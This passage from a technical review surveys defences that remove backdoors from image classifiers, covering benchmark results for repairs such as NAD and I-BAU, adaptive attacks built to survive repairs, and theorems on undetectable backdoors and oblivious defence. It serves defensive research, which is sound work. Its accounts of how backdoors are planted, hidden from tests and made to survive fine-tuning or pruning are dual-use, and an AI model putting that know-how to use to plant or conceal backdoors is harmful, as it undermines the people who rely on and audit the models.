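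The benchmark's WaNet and Input-Aware networks are under-trained. This distorts the clean-accuracy figures, but it doesn't explain why fine-tuning, fine-pruning and NAD remove WaNet. Xu and colleagues found that these repairs reduced the ASR to 5% or less in 21 of 24 cases on under-trained WaNet networks and in all 33 cases on fully trained ones. Under-training BadNets networks in the same way reduced the number of successes from 33 to 15 out of 33.

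### From MNIST to ImageNet-1K

Abad and colleagues surveyed 183 defence papers from 2018 to 2025, almost all from nine leading AI and security conferences. Most papers used about three data sets and one to three kinds of network. Nearly 60% of the defences work on a network after it has been trained.

They also tested 16 defences themselves, on MNIST, CIFAR-100 and ImageNet-1K. The networks were ResNet-18, VGG-19, DenseNet-121 and ViT-B/16, and the attacks were BadNets, Blended, WaNet, Narcissus and AdvDoor, which uses a universal adversarial pattern as its trigger. The poisoning rates were 0.5%, 1%, 5% and 20%, with 0% as a control. They completed 2,798 runs.

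Half of the 16 defences work on a trained network, but most of those only detect backdoors or filter incoming images. NAD and I-BAU are the two repairs with results on all three data sets. On MNIST, NAD kept clean accuracy between 92% and 99% and left an attack success rate (ASR) of about 10% to 18%. If the review included images from the target class when calculating ASR, those images would account for about ten percentage points of it, so the remaining backdoor may have been weaker than these figures suggest.

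The table gives averages over attacks and architectures for the two larger data sets.

| Data set | Poisoning rate | NAD: clean accuracy | NAD: ASR | I-BAU: clean accuracy | I-BAU: ASR |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-100 | 0 | 68.3% | 0.6% | 39.6% | 0.6% |
| CIFAR-100 | 0.5% | 65.1% | 32.0% | 39.4% | 24.6% |
| CIFAR-100 | 5% | 61.8% | 20.5% | 38.6% | 25.9% |
| CIFAR-100 | 20% | 62.1% | 25.0% | 38.2% | 26.2% |
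| ImageNet-1K | 0 | 0.1% | 50.0% | 1.2% | 0.1% |
| ImageNet-1K | 0.5% | 0.1% | 42.9% | 2.1% | 0.1% |
| ImageNet-1K | 5% | 0.1% | 50.0% | 1.7% | 4.4% |
| ImageNet-1K | 20% | 0.1% | 50.0% | 1.0% | 0.3% |

The CIFAR-100 backdoors had an average ASR of about 74% without any defence, so both repairs weakened them considerably. NAD had the best overall results of the 16 defences tested on CIFAR-100, but the tests did not include FT-SAM, FST, D3 or SAU. The Blended attack, which NAD failed to remove from CIFAR-10 networks, was also much weaker on CIFAR-100. Before any repair, it worked on only 37% to 51% of triggered images on the three convolutional networks.

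On ImageNet-1K, both repairs destroyed the network. With 1,000 classes, a network that gave the same answer for every image would have an accuracy of 0.1%, as these did. The ASRs for NAD also fit this explanation. Such a network has an ASR of either 0% or 100%, so the average would be 50.0% if its answer was the target class in half the runs, or 42.9% if it was in three out of seven.

Metasift was the only defence that did well on ImageNet-1K, with a clean accuracy of about 71% and an attack success rate of at most 1.4%. But it works by picking out clean images from the training set, so it would not help someone who has only the finished network.

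### The argument over default settings

Abad and colleagues ran every defence with the default settings in its official code. They point out that most papers found their settings by experiment and give no strategy for choosing them in a new situation. A model's owner would probably start with the defaults too. Using the defaults also treats all 16 defences alike. Tuning each one for every data set would have taken far more computing time and left room for favouritism.

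However, the experiment may measure how well the default settings transfer rather than how well the method works. Abad and colleagues accept that they probably underestimated several defences. Metasift's results support this suspicion, since its clean accuracy was about 71% on ImageNet-1K but only about 12% on CIFAR-100, an easier data set. Suitable settings can also differ a great deal between data sets. When Iwahana and colleagues repaired networks with their own method, they weighted the loss on altered features at 2.0 for GTSRB and 0.1 for Tiny ImageNet.

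An owner would notice that a repaired ImageNet network had an accuracy of 0.1%, and could lower the learning rate or stop earlier without knowing anything about the trigger. The ImageNet results therefore show that the default settings of NAD and I-BAU are unusable there, but not what a careful owner could achieve. Retuning may help NAD more than I-BAU, because Wu and colleagues found that I-BAU's results on CIFAR-10 depended little on its main setting, whereas those of the pruning methods ANP and CLP depended strongly on theirs.

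Choosing a defence's settings with knowledge of the trigger can make the defence look better than it is. BackdoorBench chooses the pruning threshold for Adversarial Neuron Pruning (ANP) using the attack success rate (ASR) on test images, which a defender who doesn't know the trigger can't measure. With thresholds chosen this way, ANP lowered accuracy by 2.49 percentage points on networks without a backdoor. The loss rose to 6.44 points when Xu and colleagues chose the threshold with a rule that doesn't use the ASR.

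Abad and colleagues also measured how much each defence's ASR varied between data sets. For each combination of attack, network and poisoning rate, they took the average distance of the three data sets' ASRs from their mean. I-BAU had one of the lowest scores, partly because it destroyed the ImageNet networks, which then rarely gave either the target class or the correct one. A low score is therefore evidence of consistency only when considered alongside clean accuracy.

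### Vision transformers and large pretrained networks

On CIFAR-100, many defences did worst on the vision transformer. Trap and Replace, which intervenes during training, left an ASR of about 7% on DenseNet-121 and 51% on ViT-B/16. On MNIST, many defences that preserved the accuracy of convolutional networks considerably lowered the transformer's. FST and LMR have removed backdoors from transformers in their developers' tests, so the architecture doesn't rule out repair.

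Some of the difference arises because the attacks are stronger on some architectures than on others. Before any defence, Blended had an ASR of 99% on the CIFAR-100 transformer, compared with 37% to 51% on the convolutional networks. In BackdoorBench, attacks that alter each image differently, such as WaNet and SSBA, were generally weaker on VGG19-BN. Wu and colleagues suggest that the shortcut connections in other architectures, which carry a layer's input forward past the layer, may amplify the trigger's effect. Anyone comparing repairs across architectures therefore needs the ASR before the repair as well as after it.

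Many repairs that work on convolutional networks work less well on transformers, which is partly why the TrojAI programme developed MergeGuard. According to Reese and colleagues, MergeGuard gradually makes the activation functions between fully connected layers linear. Two adjacent layers with nothing nonlinear between them are equivalent to one, so the repairer can merge them, removing layers that contain backdoor-related units. The repaired transformers had up to 15% fewer parameters and lost no accuracy.

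The transformer in Abad and colleagues' tests classified 91% of clean CIFAR-100 images correctly, an accuracy that usually requires pretraining on a larger data set. Tests on larger models are rare. *Purifying Backdoored Large Vision-Language Models by Removing Hijacked Directions* (2026) mainly repairs image-captioning models, but it also applies its method, with the same settings, to an ImageNet-1K classifier built on a large version of CLIP. That experiment uses only the BadNets attack, which most repairs easily remove from smaller networks.

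### Clean-label triggers

Almost all the evidence on clean-label attacks in Abad and colleagues' experiments comes from CIFAR-100, because Narcissus, the only clean-label attack they used, had an attack success rate below 1% on MNIST and below 2% on ImageNet-1K before any defence. On ImageNet-1K, even altering every image in the target class would poison only about 0.1% of the training set.

On CIFAR-100, where Narcissus worked on 47% to 84% of triggered images, the defences that reduced its ASR most also reduced clean accuracy to below 10%. Trap and Replace gave the best compromise, with an ASR of about 22% and an accuracy of about 53%, but it requires the defender to control training. NAD almost eliminated the effect of simpler triggers while keeping 60% to 70% accuracy.

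Correct labels on the poisoned images don't by themselves make a backdoor hard to remove. Plain fine-tuning removed SIG, a clean-label attack, from CIFAR-10 networks at 10% poisoning. Abad and colleagues attribute the difficulty of removing Narcissus, another clean-label attack, to its trigger, which blends into the image content. Testing a repair on one clean-label attack is therefore not enough to claim that it works against them in general.

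### Networks that never had a backdoor

An owner who repairs every downloaded network will mostly repair clean ones. To measure how much accuracy clean networks lose when repaired, Xu and colleagues trained pairs of CIFAR-10 networks with the same settings and random seed. One network in each pair had a BadNets backdoor at 10% poisoning, while the other's training set contained at most ten altered images, too few to create a backdoor. The table gives the average loss of clean accuracy in percentage points, with a 95% interval for the clean networks.

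| Repair | Loss on backdoored networks | Loss on clean networks |
|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuning | 1.01 | 0.13 (0.06 to 0.21) |
| NAD | 2.10 | 0.33 (0.24 to 0.42) |
| Fine-pruning | −0.22 | 1.05 (0.84 to 1.25) |
| Neural Cleanse | 1.53 | 1.31 (0.10 to 2.51) |
| ANP | 6.50 | 2.49 (0.39 to 4.60) |
| SAU | 1.39 | 2.70 (2.31 to 3.08) |
| I-BAU | 3.85 | 5.70 (3.99 to 7.42) |

Fine-tuning and NAD barely reduced the accuracy of clean networks, but they also failed against full-image triggers. SAU and I-BAU reduced accuracy more on clean networks than on backdoored ones. The clean networks started with accuracy about two percentage points higher, and SAU tends to bring networks to roughly the same accuracy wherever they start, so those that start higher lose more.

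Neural Cleanse retrains a network only if it finds a suspicious class, but in Xu and colleagues' tests it flagged 16 of 50 clean networks. When a wrongly flagged network was fully trained, retraining lowered its accuracy by about three points.

The accuracy lost to a repair also depends on the size of the clean set. Fine-pruning lowered a clean network's accuracy by 3.79 points when the clean set was 1% of the training set, but by only 0.28 points when it was the whole training set. Two papers that use different amounts of clean data can therefore report different accuracy losses for the same repair.

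Repair reduces the accuracy of clean networks much more on harder data sets, at least with default settings. Abad and colleagues' clean CIFAR-100 networks had an average accuracy of about 80% before any defence, 68.3% after NAD and 39.6% after I-BAU. On ImageNet-1K, both methods reduced average accuracy from about 69% to almost zero, so an owner who ran either one as a precaution would have made a working network useless.

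### Repeated runs

Abad and colleagues repeated one experiment ten times, using BadNets on a CIFAR-100 ResNet-18 at 0.5% poisoning. Clean accuracy was stable for most defences, but for more than half of them the attack success rate varied so widely that a single run could make the defence look excellent or useless.

Removal was more consistent at 10% poisoning on CIFAR-10. Xu and colleagues found that every repair in the table except Neural Cleanse reduced the BadNets ASR to 5% or less in all 11 runs, while Neural Cleanse did so in eight. But the damage to clean networks varied much more between runs for some methods than for others. The intervals in the table imply a standard deviation of about 0.1 points for fine-tuning, 2.5 for I-BAU and 3.1 for ANP. An owner who ran ANP once could easily lose nothing or six points.

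An owner with one network learns more from the share of runs in which the repair succeeded, and the worst clean accuracy among them, than from the mean attack success rate. Abad and colleagues recommend that papers at least report the standard deviation alongside the average.

### Time and memory

Only about 5% of the papers surveyed by Abad and colleagues report how long the defence takes to run. The survey's own experiments took more than 170 days of computing time, or about an hour and a half per completed run. This figure leaves out failed runs, so it understates the time an owner might need. Several ImageNet-1K runs hit time limits of 10 or 24 hours, and some failed after using more than 300 GB of memory.

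Running time varies greatly by method. CLP takes seconds. In 2020, Pang and colleagues measured average times of about 30 minutes for Neural Cleanse, 35 minutes for fine-pruning and nearly five hours for adversarial retraining, which trains the network to resist small harmful changes to its input.

Running time can also depend on whether the network has a backdoor. Abad and colleagues found that some defences ran faster on clean networks and others ran slower, perhaps because the slower ones keep searching when they find nothing. A time measured only on backdoored networks may therefore be wrong for clean ones, which are likely to be most of the networks an owner checks.

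Reese and colleagues suggest using a fast filter to reject suspicious images while the network is in use, then repairing the network offline with a slower method that uses the rejected images. This would help only if the filter caught some images that actually contain the trigger, but those images would provide evidence about the trigger that a clean set cannot.

### Attackers who know the repair

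Most of these results are for fixed attacks, which the attacker designed without a particular repair in mind. An adaptive attacker knows which repair the owner is likely to use and designs the backdoor to survive it. Researchers publish their repair methods, usually with code, so an attacker can easily learn how they work.

Results against fixed attacks give an upper bound on protection. An adaptive attacker can still use any of the fixed attacks, so having more options can never make the best available attack weaker:

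highest ASR over all possible attacks ≥ highest ASR over the attacks tested

The average over the tested attacks isn't this kind of bound. In the CIFAR-10 comparison of seven attacks described earlier, Blended's ASR after I-BAU was about four times I-BAU's average, so an attacker who had read the results would choose Blended, and one who designed a new attack might do even better.

Adapting an attack to a repair helps more against some repairs than others. Liu and colleagues designed a backdoor that made pruning much less effective. Wei and colleagues built backdoors to resist fine-tuning, and these survived FT-SAM but mostly did not survive D3. Adapting can also weaken the attack, as happened with an attack designed to avoid CLIP-Inspector.

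Pang and colleagues adapted one attack to each of four defences: adversarial retraining, a method that cleans incoming images, a filter that rejects suspicious ones, and a scan of the network. Each adapted version worked better against its defence than the original attack did. But adapting to the filter made the backdoor easier for the scan to find, so combining different kinds of defence may make a network harder to attack than relying on one.

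A repair can create new weaknesses for an attacker to use. In one experiment, a backdoored ten-class network was trained to ignore the real trigger, and Neural Cleanse then reported no remaining backdoor. A different scan found a small pattern for each of the ten classes, each effective on about 94% of images. Before the repair, the same scan had found one only for the original target class.

Abad and colleagues found that 58% of the papers they counted tested defences against adaptive attackers (55% at AI conferences and 67% at security conferences), although their introduction says researchers almost never do this. The count is the better guide to how common these tests are, but it doesn't measure how hard researchers tried to defeat their own defences. A weak adaptive test can barely lower the upper bound on how well a defence works.

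## What can be proved about removing an unknown backdoor

A theorem can cover every attack that fits its assumptions, including attacks nobody has invented yet, while experiments cover only the attacks that someone has tried. But few of these assumptions describe an image classifier trained on photographs.

### Backdoors that no efficient test can detect

Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues (2022), in *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models*, compare an honest training procedure with one that plants a backdoor. They call the backdoor undetectable if every efficient test flags the networks from both procedures almost equally often:

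|Pr(test flags a backdoored network) − Pr(test flags an honest one)| is negligible

A test is efficient if its running time grows no faster than a polynomial in a security parameter *n*. A difference is negligible if it shrinks faster than 1 divided by any polynomial in *n*.

They proved three results, which differ in what the tester can see:

| What the tester sees | Networks covered | Assumption |
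|---|---|---|
| only the outputs for inputs the tester submits | any classifier | some functions are easy to compute but hard to reverse |
| all weights and the training data | one hidden layer of random cosine features | certain problems about lattices (regular grids of points) are hard even for quantum computers |
| all weights and the training data | one hidden layer of random ReLU units | a faint pattern in a few coordinates of high-dimensional noise is hard to find |

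Nobody has proved any of these assumptions, though much of cryptography depends on the first two. The guarantee for ReLU units is also weaker than the definition above. Eggen and colleagues note that the tester's advantage shrinks towards zero but is not negligible in the strict sense.

Only the result in the first row applies to a network like ResNet-18, because the other two require a hidden layer whose random weights stay fixed during training. But the first result doesn't protect the backdoor from someone who inspects the weights, as a repairer can. The other two results also require the attacker to control the training process. Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues suspect that an attacker who only alters training data would leave detectable traces.

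An undetectable backdoor may also add little to what an attacker could do without it. According to *Statistically Undetectable Backdoors in Deep Neural Networks* (2026), someone without the secret key can efficiently outperform the attacker who planted the lattice-based backdoor. Removing the backdoor would therefore leave the network about as easy to fool as before.

### What this implies for repair

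An undetectable backdoor may still be removable, but the owner can't learn anything about it from how the network responds to an efficient repair. If such a repair lowered accuracy more on backdoored networks than on honest ones, running it and measuring the drop would be an efficient test for the backdoor, which the theorem rules out. For the same reason, if the repair fails, no efficient test without the trigger can reveal the failure.

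Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues also proved that any network can be converted into a somewhat larger one that gives the same outputs but does not change under gradient descent, whatever the loss function. Fine-tuning such a network on clean images would leave its backdoor intact.

This result is less worrying than it sounds. The proof relies on a hard yes-or-no output, which stays the same when any single weight changes slightly, so the gradient is zero. An image classifier normally outputs probabilities, which do respond to small changes. An owner would also notice if fine-tuning left every weight unchanged. The theorem covers only gradient descent, so it does not apply to pruning or FST.

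A more realistic concern is that the backdoor's units may be inactive on every clean image and so receive no gradient. Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues found that most natural versions of the backdoor in the table's first row survive fine-tuning for this reason. Fine-pruning targets such units, but Liu and colleagues' decoy attack can make it prune the wrong ones. The 2022 paper leaves open whether the backdoors in the other two rows can survive further training.

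The same paper analyses a defence that averages the network's outputs over many noisy copies of each input, without changing the weights. Two similar images have similar noisy copies, so a small trigger cannot change the average much. The averaged outputs stay accurate if the true labels vary smoothly, but the owner needs to know an upper limit on the trigger's size.

For the white square, that limit is impractically large. If colour values run from 0 to 1, painting nine black pixels white changes 27 values by 1 each, a distance of √27, or about 5.2. To guarantee a small effect, Gaussian noise would need a standard deviation well above 5.2 in every colour value, which would hide the picture.

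### Attempts to extend the result to modern networks

*Undetectable Backdoors in Model Parameters* (Choudhary, Patlan and colleagues, 2026) gives a proof for pre-trained networks, using the same assumption about faint patterns in noise. The proof covers a fixed number of fully connected layers. It compares the backdoored network with a "clean" one made by adding random noise to the original network's weights. Eggen and colleagues object that ordinary training does not produce networks like this clean one. The proof therefore leaves open whether a test could tell the backdoored network from an ordinary one.

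In May 2026, Eggen and colleagues conjectured but did not prove that their backdoors in ResNet-18 and a vision transformer are undetectable in practice. They tried to remove the backdoors by pruning, by limiting the size of the weights and by adding random noise to them, and allowed each repair to lower clean accuracy by at most 5%. Across 16 combinations of network, data set and class pair, the ASR stayed above 50% in 46 of 48 tests. They concluded that no defence they tried neutralised the backdoor without making the network unusable.

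Their clean controls suggest that some repairs worked better than the ASR alone indicates. The lowest ASR after repair was 35%, for a ResNet-18 that classifies tissue images. The backdoored network started at 88%, but a clean network assigned 27% of the same triggered images to the target class, so the repair removed most of what the backdoor added. For one transformer trained on skin lesions, adding noise to the weights lowered the ASR to 74%, below the clean network's 88%. Other backdoors resisted repair. In the ResNet-18 test with ships described earlier, the ASR was still at least 85% after every repair, far above the clean network's 33%.

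The attack sometimes reduced accuracy by more than the repairs were allowed to. On one tissue data set, planting the backdoor reduced clean accuracy from 93% to 84%, a drop that an owner who knew the usual accuracy might notice. The tests included only five passes of fine-tuning and none of the stronger training-based repairs, such as FT-SAM, FST or D3.

### When a trigger looks like a natural feature

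Khaddaj, Leclerc and colleagues (2023), in *Rethinking Backdoor Attacks*, argue that a backdoor cannot be told apart from a natural feature of the data unless the defender makes some assumption. They support the argument with examples instead of a formal proof. It has three premises:

- A backdoor is a feature that pushes images towards one class when someone adds it, while ordinary accuracy stays the same.
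- Unaltered data sets contain features that do this too. Adding a tennis ball to an ImageNet photograph can make a network predict "tennis ball", and adding antlers to a CIFAR-10 image makes "deer" more likely.
- The defender knows nothing about which features belong in the data or what kind of trigger the attacker uses.

In one of their experiments, they pasted computer-generated hats onto some of the cats in ImageNet and left the correct label, "cat". The trained network leaned towards "cat" when a hat appeared in a picture of something else.

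If the photographers had produced exactly the same images because they liked cats in hats, training on them with the same random seed would give the same network. No analysis of the images or weights could reveal whether there had been an attacker, so the conclusion holds if the defender knows nothing else.

A repairer usually knows more than this, because the clean set contains trusted labels. A few photographs of dogs in hats, labelled "dog", are evidence that a hat should not decide the class. The repairer can't tell from them whether an attacker was involved, but doesn't need to know that to make the repair. But if only cats wear hats in the clean set, it gives the repairer no reason to remove the association between hats and cats. Antlers are an even harder case because they are real evidence of a deer, so a network that ignored them would probably recognise deer less well.

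All the repairs described earlier make some assumption, such as a small trigger or separate backdoor units. Khaddaj and colleagues propose assuming that the trigger is the strongest feature in the training set. Let *g*(*k*) be the network's average score for the labelled class on images with a feature, when exactly *k* training images contain that feature. Its strength is then:

strength at *k* = *g*(*k* + 1) − *g*(*k*)

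An exact search provably finds all the altered images and no others if the trigger is stronger, by a sufficient margin, than every other feature that appears in the same number of images. The proof also assumes that a linear formula can predict how the choice of training images affects the network's outputs. The exact search is too slow to run, so in practice the method uses an approximate search, which the proof does not cover.

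To check the assumption, they trained 100,000 CIFAR-10 networks for each of eight attack settings. It failed in one setting, where the attacker had altered 5% of the images. A random half of the training set already contained so many triggered images that adding more made no difference, so the measured strength was close to zero. Training on random subsets of 30% instead of 50% solved the problem. The method also requires the training set.

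### Removing a backdoor without detecting it

*Oblivious Defense in ML Models* (Goldwasser, Shafer and colleagues, 2024) describes how to remove a backdoor without having to detect it, and compares this to washing hands, which removes germs whether or not anyone can see them. The defender uses the suspect model to produce a new one, which is guaranteed to be accurate and to have almost the same distribution for every sufficiently accurate model the attacker could have supplied. Because the attacker's choice has almost no influence on the new model, a backdoor cannot carry over.

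The guarantee requires the suspect model to be accurate, which the defender can check on labelled examples. It also requires the true labels to have a known mathematical structure, which the defender usually has to assume.

The simplest case is a linear rule. Suppose the true rule is *y* = 2*x* + 1, but a backdoored model returns 500 at *x* = 10. The defender queries the model at two random points, say 3 and 6, and gets 7 and 13. The line through these points gives the correct value at *x* = 10, which is 21. Repeating this with other random pairs and taking the median protects against occasional wrong outputs. Most random points give correct outputs because an attacker cannot corrupt many of them without making the model inaccurate.

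To correct an answer, the defender picks random points on a line through the input. The error can grow in proportion to the number of input values, *n*, so the basic theorem guarantees a corrected answer with an error of at most δ only if the model's error is at most δ ÷ (20*n*) on most inputs. A CIFAR-10 image has 3,072 colour values, so the original answers would have to be about 61,000 times as precise as the corrected ones. A second theorem reduces this growth considerably if the errors in the true labels are random rather than malicious.

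This method corrects one answer at a time. Another of their methods produces a whole clean model for inputs made of bits, each written as +1 or −1. Any function of such inputs is a weighted sum of products of bits. The method requires the true labels to be close to a function in which every weight is either zero or at least τ in size:

1. If the suspect model is accurate enough, each of its weights is within τ/3 of the corresponding weight in that function.
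2. Weights that should be zero are therefore at most τ/3, and the others are at least 2τ/3.
3. A known algorithm queries the model and lists the large weights. With overwhelming probability, the list is the same for every sufficiently accurate model.
4. The defender estimates the listed weights again from new labelled examples and discards the suspect model.

#### Why photographs do not fit

The theorems assume that inputs are spread evenly over the space of possible inputs. For images, almost every input would then look like random static. Photographs occupy a tiny part of that space, and labels such as "cat" or "truck" have no clear meaning in the rest of it. A classifier's answers to static therefore would not help correct its answer to a photograph.

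There is also no obvious reason why the true class should be close to a linear rule, a low-degree polynomial or a short weighted sum of products of pixels. Moving a frog a few pixels to the left changes most of the pixel values but not the class.

The accuracy condition is also strict. For two classes, the method for bits requires an error rate of at most (τ/12)². The squares of the weights add up to 1, so τ is at most 1 and the error rate must be no higher than 1/144, or about 0.7%. The clean ResNet-18 in Min and colleagues' CIFAR-10 tests gets nearly 5% of images wrong, though the comparison is rough because it distinguishes ten classes.

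A defender who can only query the model has to assume something about the data. Goldwasser, Shafer and colleagues show that if the labels have no structure, the number of examples needed to learn a new model from scratch is at most a constant multiple of the total number of examples and queries needed for the repair. Their lower bound does not cover a defender who can also read the weights. They regard their positive results as preliminary evidence that similar methods could one day work on real systems.

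### Guarantees that need training data or triggered images

Someone who has the training set can obtain a different kind of certificate. Khaddaj and colleagues describe defences that train separate networks on separate parts of the data and classify each image by a vote among them. Each altered training image can affect only one network. If 150 networks vote for "frog" and 60 for the runner-up, 44 altered images could move at most 44 votes, and "frog" would still win by 106 to 104. But an attacker who alters 1% of CIFAR-10 changes 500 images, far more than the 44 in this example. Splitting the data also lowers accuracy. These defences prevent a backdoor from having an effect, but do not repair a network that has already been trained.

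Another approach is to detect a triggered input when it arrives. *Backdoor defense, learnability and obfuscation* (Christiano, Hilton and colleagues, 2024) studies a game in which the attacker must make a two-class model misclassify one randomly chosen input while changing its answers on at most a fraction ε of ordinary inputs. The defender sees the model and one input, and must decide whether that input is the trigger.

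With unlimited computing power, the defender can almost always succeed if and only if ε is much smaller than 1 divided by the model class's VC dimension. The VC dimension is the size of the largest set of inputs that models in the class can label in every possible way. For networks with millions of weights, it can be millions or more, so the guarantee applies only to extremely rare changes.

A defender with realistic computing power can still succeed for any class of models that is efficient to learn. But under cryptographic assumptions, no efficient defence works for the class of all reasonably sized programs. Under the same assumptions, no efficient repair for that class can always restore the original answer on the trigger and keep the other answers. With such a repair, the defender could run the models from before and after it and flag any input on which they disagreed. This impossibility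 result does not show that ordinary trained image classifiers are this hard to defend.

Kaneko (2026), in *Poisoning-Based Backdoors Are Not Cryptographic*, proved a more encouraging result for backdoors that enter a network only through the labels of altered training data. The result assumes that the defender has the network's weights, knows the training procedure, and holds as many examples as the attacker used, drawn from the same distribution and each marked as triggered or not. The defender can then repeat the attacker's training to get a model that recognises the trigger about as reliably as the backdoored network does.

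Kaneko's theorem concerns reconstructing the trigger condition, not detecting or removing the backdoor, and the experiments use language models. The theorem offers little to an owner who has only clean images. An owner with enough triggered images could also try exact repair directly.
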